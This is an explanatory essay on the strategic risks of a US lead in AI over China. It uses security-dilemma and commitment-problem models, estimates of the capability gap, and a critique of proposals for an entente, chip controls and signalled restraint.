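# How democracies could keep a technological lead without provoking their rivals

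## Why a technological lead can alarm a rival

A state that leads its rivals in an important technology usually grows richer from it and, where the technology has military uses, stronger. Its rivals may tolerate this for decades, but a government that expects the gap to become permanent has reason to act before that happens. It may attack the leader, sabotage the leader's laboratories, or rush its own programme and neglect safety. This old problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads, China is second, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Strategists disagree over whether democracies can keep such a lead without provoking the state behind them, and most of their disagreements depend on a few ideas from the study of war.

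### Dual-use technology and the security dilemma

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, so civilian progress adds military power whether or not anyone intends it. A nuclear reactor that makes electricity, for example, can also make plutonium. AI is harder to sort into civilian and military parts. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on the race to build AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In one of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs visible plants and is used in only a small part of the economy. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors trying to tell them apart would have to look into both commercial and military secrets.

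Private ownership does little to reassure a rival. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought, built AlphaGo, a program that surpassed human players of the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

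A technological lead can easily create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Robert Jervis set out the idea in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Neither side has to want war. One government arms because it is afraid, and its neighbour, who sees the weapons but can't tell that fear is the motive, arms in turn. This seems to confirm that the first government was right to worry.

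Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a small edge then becomes dangerous and waiting becomes risky. He argued that it is also worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Building fortresses shows that a state means to stay at home, but building defensive weapons that would serve just as well for an invasion does not.

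AI does badly on the second condition, if Vaynman and Volpe are right. Experts disagree about the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports warnings that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Even a purely defensive use of AI could frighten a nuclear-armed state. A shield that stopped every missile would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation, so a rival has reason to see it as a threat.

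### Preventive and preemptive attack

A frightened state can attack preemptively, because it believes the other side is about to strike, or preventively, because it expects the other side to grow stronger and prefers to fight now, even without an imminent threat. The usual example of a preemptive attack is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, while Egyptian divisions stood in the Sinai, although historians still argue over what Egypt intended. Israel attacked preventively in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq had started it up.

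The remedies also differ. Having forces that can survive a first strike reassures a government that fears an imminent attack, because it no longer needs to strike first to avoid ruin. Such forces do much less to reassure a government that worries about its position in five years, unless it expects them to still work then.

AI could feed both fears. Rendall and colleagues argue that worries about a disarming first strike, even unjustified ones, might make states quicker to attack preemptively in a crisis. A rival whose relative power is declining has a motive to attack preventively. In both cases, the danger depends on what leaders believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that even if an AI-enabled strike that destroyed every enemy missile proved technically impossible, the fear that a rival was close to achieving it could still lead a government to attack. His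 list of possible attacks includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, some of which the attacker could hope to keep secret.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Most technological leads threaten a rival's income or prestige. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position, would threaten much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the definition Patell and Guest use also requires both dominance and permanence. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lacked at least permanence, since it lasted only from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

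For a technological lead to be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would have to overcome the rival's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike), or at least reduce the expected damage to a level it could bear. Analysts dispute whether any lead in AI could make either possible.

The reason some of them take the idea seriously is that AI can help to build better AI. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months might widen into a gap that would once have taken many years to open. Researchers call the extreme version of this process an intelligence explosion, and its product superintelligence: AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The word has acquired a looser official use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* records that the White House and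 President Donald Trump now prefer "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.)

The worst case for the state left behind is that the winner uses its position to end that state's independence. Patell and Guest call this "trampling" and think a government that expected it might even risk nuclear war to prevent it. American politicians have talked openly about winning an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the government fund a race to general AI modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

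### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some bargain that leaves both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why states sometimes fail to find one. One reason is that states have secrets and reasons to bluff about them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because nobody can hold the side growing stronger to its word later. Powell developed this second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can make negotiations fail even when neither side is hiding anything.

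For example, suppose that a leader and a rival have 100 units of wealth to divide each year for five years, 500 in all. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 20. War is therefore worth 230 to each side (half of 500, less 20). Together they would get 460 from fighting and 500 from peace.

Suppose the leader's technology improves so that in a year the rival's chance of winning will be only 10%. By then 400 will remain to divide, and fighting would be worth 20 to the rival (10% of 400, minus 20). A leader free to set the terms at that point has no reason to offer more than 20 in total for the remaining years, because the rival could get no more by going to war.

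In the first year, both sides can foresee this. The most the leader can hand over at once is that year's entire wealth, 100. Together with the 20 the rival can expect afterwards, that makes 120, which is 110 less than the rival expects from attacking immediately, so no payment that year can close the gap.

| Outcome over the five years | Rival | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| War now (expected value) | 230 | 230 |
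| Peace, with the rival given all of year one and 20 afterwards | 120 | 380 |
| An equal split that lasts | 250 | 250 |

As the bottom row shows, both sides would do better than they would by fighting under any split that gave the rival between 46 and 54 a year for all five years. But a leader that promised 50 a year could cut the rival's share to 5 after the first year, and the rival would then do no better by fighting. The rival knows this, so it attacks in year one. Neither government has misjudged the other, and the leader may sincerely intend to keep its promise when it makes it.

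The danger eases if the rival's decline is slower or war is costlier. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 40%, war next year would still be worth 140 to it, and a payment of 90 today would make waiting worthwhile. The break-even point is 37.5%, so a slow decline leaves room for compensation but a steep one does not. If war cost each side 150, attacking now would be worth only 100 to the rival, and the leader could match that out of the first year's wealth. Nuclear weapons make real wars costlier, so a lead that threatened to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces would be much more alarming than one that only made the leader rich.

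The rival's certainty about its decline also matters. In the example, it knows that it will decline. If it instead thought it might stay level at 50%, and put the odds of the steep decline below about 31%, a large enough payment in the first year could again keep the peace.

If the rival's relative power will fall steeply and the rival expects this, generosity now is not enough, and the leader also has to make a believable promise about how it will share later gains. In the example, the leader would have to guarantee the rival 130 of the last 400, on top of everything produced in the first year, and keep that guarantee even when it could profit by breaking it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that a penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and that a state's good behaviour while others can restrain it is weak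 evidence of how it will behave once they cannot.

### How large the American lead is

How closely the real situation matches this example depends partly on how far ahead the United States is, and there is no agreed figure for that. Many studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. This comparison roughly stands in for China against the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

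The smallest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests. That model, Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic, had reached it 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

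The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

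President Trump's estimate is larger still. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to CBS News, adding that some people said two years. He was explaining why he did not want to open American AI to China. David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, had put the lead at six to nine months when arguing that every month counted, in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Neither figure is a measurement, and each suited the argument the speaker was making.

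Much of the spread among the actual measurements comes from the choice of test, because a model can be close behind on average but far behind at one dangerous task. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general index. But the British and American government testing institutes also tried it on 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

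The measured gap also seems to depend on whether developers can see the questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, plausibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If so, the private figure would be the better guide to ability on new problems.

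The American and British government institutes have also reached different estimates for the same Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, the American institute, judged it about eight months behind on a broad set of tests in April 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

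Some reports measure the gap in performance rather than time, which makes it look nearly closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put it at around 3% in October. The Next Web (2026) gives a similar figure of 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. That figure is based on a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers, on which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage is close to meaningless because such ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink it without changing how the models compare. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100.

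Another weakness of all the estimates in months is that they count from a model's public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the American lead. American laboratories also have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, and the article describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past trends. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Trump's figure of a year or more is therefore closer to the lead America might have if nobody could copy its models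 than to any published comparison of models. The actual gap could still grow closer to his figure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could help widen it to nine months.

Unreleased models make it hard for Beijing to judge the gap. Chinese experts can test a public American model, but they cannot test one that exists only on a company's own computers, or check an American assurance that no unreleased model is much stronger. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may reach quite different views of the balance between them. In the terms of the worked example, the rival does not know how steep its decline will be or whether it has already begun. That uncertainty could make the rival patient, but it could also lead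 a cautious general staff to plan for the worst.

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from this. Sarah Kreps thinks the murky period before general AI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the hazard, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but companies that keep their models secret have little commercial reason to provide it.

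In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Better measurement would not settle the question. Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. A rival that reads the policy the same way has no reason to expect the gap to stop growing at a size it could accept.

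### The strategies on offer

Proposals for dealing with this vary. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and others who favour a wider lead would use it to negotiate from a stronger position. Patell and Guest examine how America could keep its lead while making a promise of restraint that rivals would believe. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would deter the others from seeking a monopoly by being ready to sabotage the attempt. Some critics of MAIM would build resilience instead, so that no rival's AI could do decisive harm. Others would replace the race with an agreement that each side could verify.

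## The case for widening the lead and bargaining from strength

Supporters of a wider lead fear what a dictatorship could do with AI. Surveillance software that reads everything and drones that obey every order would free a ruler from relying on police and soldiers who might refuse. A ruler who led the world in AI could coerce other countries as well. Supporters want a coalition of democracies to build the most powerful systems first, with enough time to do it carefully. The coalition would then offer terms to its rivals, who by then would have good reason to accept.

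### How the strategy took shape

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had little faith in treaties because, if a lead of a few months could settle the contest, a government that had promised to slow down would have strong reason to race in secret and to suspect others of doing the same. Arms control could hold in the 1980s, he argued, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. He saw no similar margin of safety in AI, so he relied instead on the democracies having a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years.

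Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer its other benefits to countries that supported their coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain than facing a superior enemy. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), along with Amodei's hope that the result could be an "eternal 1991".

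Amodei has since put more weight on holding China back than on speed. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that accelerating can keep a country ahead but uses up the time it wants for caution, whereas export controls widen the gap without doing so. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, a comparison that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, Amodei was describing the pace of progress as a sign "that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News, but he still wanted strict limits on chip exports.

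### Widening the gap

The most detailed plan for widening the lead is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to keep up but lack the chips, and that they stay close by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. It wants Washington to spend more on enforcement, close the loophole that permits renting abroad, and tighten controls on the equipment and servicing that Chinese chip factories need. It also wants Congress to make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal.

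iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says* reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fake accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation takes computing power, so Anthropic expects chip controls to slow it as well as original research.

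It is uncertain whether denial will work, but it has started to worry Chinese developers. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reported that in July Anthropic was still warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing access. This is the company's own forecast, and it assumes a harsher restriction than any Moonshot had yet faced.

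Anthropic illustrates the stakes with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with their lead growing. In the other, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China puts them to use faster, sells cheap systems across poorer countries and gives its military hackers better tools.

Anthropic's paper describes America's advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression, and has no third scenario in which the democracies win a commanding lead and Beijing reacts violently. That advantage may well deter a government that hopes to gain something by attacking, but it would do much less to deter one that attacks because it expects to be helpless in two years.

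### Spending part of the lead on safety

Supporters of this strategy want a lead partly so that they can give up some of it for safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gives the example of a country that is two years ahead and spends six months of that making sure its systems are safe. Aschenbrenner had similarly written of "cashing in" part of the lead. He imagined a six-month delay at a critical point, or a large share of the available computing power going to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

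Proponents want to widen the lead first because a pause would shrink it. If the leader loses a month of its lead for every month a pause lasts, a six-month pause would leave 18 months of a 24-month lead, or six months of a 12-month lead. It would leave only one month of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured. If the lead is about three months, as Raschka estimates, China would end up three months ahead. The actual loss could be smaller or larger. Chinese laboratories that depend on copying American models would have less to copy during a pause, so they would slow down too. But if AI had begun to speed up AI research, each month would matter far more than it does today.

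The plan also needs a government willing to give up some of its lead for safety, because a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei proposes using laws, which can bind all of the companies at once. Opponents of AI safety laws say that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and he told ChinaTalk that they are right as long as the race is close. With a comfortable lead, that objection would no longer hold.

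Events in September 2026 give some reason to doubt this. Amodei proposed putting independent safety reviewers inside AI companies, then agreeing on common industry standards across democratic countries, and eventually reaching global agreements. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with his call to slow down. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, Trump disagreed, saying that the government already had enough power over the companies and that restrictions could strengthen China's position.

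If Trump is right that America leads by at least a year, it could already give up some of that lead to pause for safety. But fear of China is a reason to keep a lead as well as to build one, and Qian got no clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough. Until Washington has an answer, any safety pause will look like a concession to Beijing.

### The terms for a rival

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both model the plan for sharing AI's benefits on an earlier nuclear bargain. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return most of them agreed not to build bombs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, approve new medicines jointly so that patients get them sooner, and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. The incentive to join would grow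 steadily, and he hopes that the whole world would eventually do so.

For a middle-sized democracy this could be a very good offer. What it would mean for China depends on which text one reads.

| Text | What China would get | What China would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | No interference in its affairs, and a share of the peaceful benefits | Safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology |
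| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | The benefits of AI, and no superior enemy to fight | An end to its competition with democracies |
| ChinaTalk interview (2025) | Paid use of American models for medicine, energy and similar work | Blocks on military uses, and international rules drawn up under American leadership |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Talks between experts on AI safety | American leverage over AI rules, trade and strategic competition |
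| Amodei (June 2026) | Membership of the coalition, if it meets the standards | Those standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression |

Aschenbrenner's terms would leave the Chinese Communist Party in charge at home, but Amodei's coalition would require it to give up methods of control that, by Anthropic's account, it already uses widely, above all in Xinjiang. If the party thinks its survival depends on those methods, it would see joining as a slower way of losing power. The phrase "eternal 1991" would not reassure it either, since the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

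Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But the limits he treats as absolute, on mass surveillance and propaganda at home, protect a democracy's own citizens rather than its rivals. The Decoder also reports that he favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", nearly the opposite of the noninterference that Aschenbrenner would guarantee. Officials in Beijing cannot know which policy a victorious coalition would follow.

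Paid access to American models is a more modest offer. Amodei suggested that people in China could use them to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while the provider blocked questions about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. China would get much of the economic benefit without getting help with weapons, but the provider could cut off access at any time. Amodei made the same point about renting in that interview, when he explained why he worried less about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres than about their buying them. His company, Anthropic, is currently less generous than his proposal. It restricts access to Claude by region and accused the three Chinese companies of evading those restrictions.

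None of these texts explains how to reassure a rival while the gap is growing. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese AI experts "when possible", and thinks they will be most productive if America has a large lead in capability, because America would then have more influence over safety in China. It reports that more Chinese researchers are worrying about AI risks, but that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. It responds to the danger of a hostile reaction only by hoping for peaceful relations and saying that its quarrel is with authoritarian government, not the Chinese people. This does not reassure the party leaders, who run that government and would decide whether to attack.

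Aschenbrenner does acknowledge the problem, and he would offer his deal partly to avoid a desperate attempt at sabotage, but he doesn't say what would make an overwhelmingly stronger America keep its word. Amodei told ChinaTalk that simply crushing America's adversaries would not work, that a lead would let America make "more magnanimous decisions", and that it should start thinking about them now. More than a year later, he specified in his June essay what coalition members would receive, but offered no guarantee to a state that stayed outside. He described the coalition as the best position from which to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to repression.

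### Objections from Tegmark and Current Affairs

Tegmark calls the entente a delusion. He argues that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because nobody yet knows how to control the AI it would produce. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that people can control, but would have to hold back more general systems until they could show that people can control those too.

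Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think that people could lose control of advanced AI. They disagree with Tegmark about whether a lead of months would be enough to prevent it. In 2024 Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that anyone would solve the control problem in time if companies simply kept scaling up. Amodei's call to slow down brings his position somewhat closer to Tegmark's. It doesn't address the claim that Western racing makes China race, because denying a country chips also shows it how much the technology matters.

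*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Current Affairs' response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, attacks the strategy on different grounds. It points out that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma. He presents the arming of democracies as defence and does not ask how it looks to their rivals. The word "entente" recalls the alliances of 1914, which turned a local crisis into a world war. The magazine also argues that repression at home doesn't make a country a threat abroad, and that the United States has recently been the more aggressive power. Its examples include the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland.

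The omission is real, and it recurs in Anthropic's May paper. The magazine's judgment of China is less convincing, because Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. But the security dilemma depends on what Chinese leaders fear from a much stronger America, not on which country has behaved worse. Even Mowshowitz, who supports the chip controls, thinks the United States is probably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. One easy improvement would be for America to keep the controls and drop the talk of victory, although Beijing would still judge it mainly by the controls.

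The main reply to both critics is that a close race would be worse. Amodei argues that if the two countries were level at every stage, each would have good economic and military reasons to press on, and neither could risk stopping to check its work. Anthropic adds that companies would rush out new models without careful testing and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. Aschenbrenner expects a tight race to also be militarily unstable, since each side would keep inventing weapons that upset the balance.

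This is a strong argument against parity, at least while no agreement restrains either side, but it mostly concerns accidents and haste. A country with a comfortable lead has more time to find out whether its systems are safe. That doesn't mean its rival will leave it alone in the meantime, and a government could reasonably fear both a close race and a runaway lead, for different reasons.

### When a rival would be most tempted to act

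At the first stage, when America tightens its controls on chips and copying, war would make little sense for China. The controls slow it down and cost it money, but leave its nuclear forces as safe as before. It could respond with much less harm to itself by smuggling chips, building its own or stealing American models. Theft would also directly narrow the gap. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that weak security made theft easy, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping the most powerful models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging", though possible.

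Rivals would be most tempted to attack later, once the gap had begun to widen quickly but before the leader had turned it into weapons or defences. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that states would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before they produced something like an impenetrable missile shield. Yet he would offer his deal only when it was clear that America would win, and by then the most dangerous period would be ending or over.

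This timing raises the commitment problem. A leader who waits until the rival is helpless can get excellent terms, but a rival who foresees this has reason to attack first. An earlier offer would need a guarantee that would still hold after power had shifted, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei explains how America would provide one.

A safety pause could calm the rival or alarm it. Six months of visible restraint would slow the rival's decline and so weaken its reason to attack. But if the leader had paused because it had a dangerous technology in the laboratory, the rival might see those months as its last chance to destroy that technology. Much would depend on whether the leader let the rival see its own work during the pause.

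The length of the lead matters less to a rival than whether it expects the lead to grow. In early 2025 Amodei said that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible. A rival that believed him might wait, expecting to stay within reach. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is up to two years and still growing. A month after Anthropic published that scenario, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese planner who took both literally would expect China to become defenceless soon after 2028.

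A longer lead gives democracies more time to prevent accidents, but it also gives a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent more reason to attack. A one-year lead that has stopped growing could be safer than a six-month lead that is doubling every year.

### Who gains from the argument

AI companies have a commercial interest in this strategy. Controls on chips and distillation hold back Chinese competitors who sell similar models more cheaply, and Anthropic also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. It and OpenAI were competing for dominance before planned share listings. Critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Tegmark raises the possibility that "scaling quickly" is a self-serving argument against regulation, but does not pursue it.

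Amodei's proposal for slowing down drew the same suspicion. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so AI companies could coordinate on safety, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies wondered whether it would strengthen the largest firms. His June essay is harder to explain by profit alone. In it he asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, which could keep Anthropic's own products off the market. However, large companies can usually bear such rules more easily than small ones.

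Opponents of the strategy have interests too. The chipmaker Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, argues that restricting its sales only creates customers for Huawei. Chinese officials and state media say that the controls are futile, but Anthropic suspects that they are trying to influence American policy. Anthropic considers Chinese AI executives better evidence, since several have said that the shortage of American chips is holding them back. These executives may hope that complaining will get them more chips or state money, but they are also contradicting what their government says.

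## The case for keeping the lead and promising restraint

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both offer China terms, but neither explains what would make the United States keep to them after it won. Patell and Guest start from that gap and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them intact, even if its AI made it easy to do otherwise. Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the United States could keep its lead without slowing down or sharing its best models, but it would commit to not using that lead to eliminate its rivals.

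Those who suggest pairing a lead with a promise of restraint are unsure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, and they recommend restraint only as an option to weigh against others. But even if no such advantage is possible, a rival could start a war to stop America from gaining one.

### What the promise would cover

The promise would stop America from trampling on China, but little else. America could still grow richer than China, outsell it and build better weapons. Restraint applies to a country that already has a decisive advantage. Other proposals would prevent such an advantage, either by keeping the two countries' AI roughly level or by building no superintelligence at all.

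Brundage and Werner (2025) had already made a similar proposal in *America First Meets Safety First*, where they wanted America to keep leading in AI while assuring Beijing that it did not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's authority. They thought Chinese leaders might neglect safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or even declare war if they came to see American AI as a threat to the party's rule. Their assurance would protect the party, whereas Patell and Guest write about the survival and sovereignty of the state. The difference matters because a promise that protected only China's borders would leave America free to undermine the party from within.

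"Restraint" also has an older meaning in American foreign policy, as a grand strategy of fewer military commitments abroad. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply it to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They want America to strive to lead in AI, but they don't regard China's pursuit of AI as an existential threat, because American nuclear weapons keep the United States secure. On their view, a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger the United States itself. They would spend on chips, data centres and energy at home and rely less on punitive trade policy, partly because China can retaliate. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of the world's rare earths.

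Lonergan and Jensen's argument helps Patell and Guest's, although they do not propose a pledge to China. A government that accepted their argument would see little to gain from dominating China, so it would find a promise of restraint easy to keep. Beijing would still have doubts about the next government. Lonergan and Jensen would also replace some soldiers with AI-enabled drones, which Beijing could easily take for rearmament.

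### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest name two obstacles to a believable promise of restraint. One is the power shift problem, which is that the gains from dominance may far exceed any penalty for breaking the promise.

The other problem is type shift. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a trait that other states cannot observe, in this case how much it would want to trample its rivals if it could. Most models treat type as fixed, but governments change when new people take office or when those in office change their aims. No American official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival has little evidence of how any of them would use it and may assume the worst.

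### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt earlier models by Fearon and Powell into a simple three-step game to see which promises could overcome these obstacles.

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal of size m, which is a cost that it pays or agrees to risk.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
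3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c. If the leader holds back, both sides score 0.

Suppose c is 20, V_D is 80 and V_B is 100. If the rival knew the leader was aggressive and unconstrained, it would attack, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. It would wait if it knew the leader was restrained. But the rival doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, and an aggressive leader has a strong incentive to pretend to be restrained.

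Whether a signal helps depends on the kind of cost it carries. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does next. Fearon described two kinds in 1997, and Quek added two more.

A state pays *sunk costs* at once and can't recover them. It pays *instalment costs* later, whatever it does. If America builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A state *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later only if it breaks its word, as a president does by making a public promise. It pays *reducible costs* at once but can offset them by doing what it said it would. Quek's example is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which will reduce its losses if war comes. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the leader recovers its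 money by keeping the peace.

The table gives the leader's score under each kind of cost.

| Kind of cost | Rival attacks | Leader holds back | Aggressive leader exploits its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −c − m | −m | V_D − m |
| Instalment | −c | −m | V_D − m |
| Hand-tying | −c | 0 | V_D − m |
| Reducible | −c − m | 0 | V_D − m |

With sunk and instalment costs, an aggressive leader loses m whether or not it holds back, so it always does better by exploiting its advantage. A rival also can't infer restraint from a leader's willingness to accept m, because an aggressive leader would accept any loss that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 100, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 80 from dominance.

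Sunk costs can work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A country that really means to fight over a piece of territory usually cares more about it than a bluffer does, so it will give up more to convince others. But when a country promises restraint, it has more to gain from being believed if it is lying than if it is sincere.

With hand-tying, the leader loses m only if it breaks its word. With reducible costs, it also loses m if the rival attacks. If m is at least 80, an aggressive leader gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so it sends the same signal as a restrained leader and then behaves the same way. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it can safely wait. If m is below 80, an aggressive leader will send the signal, wait for its advantage and then break its promise.

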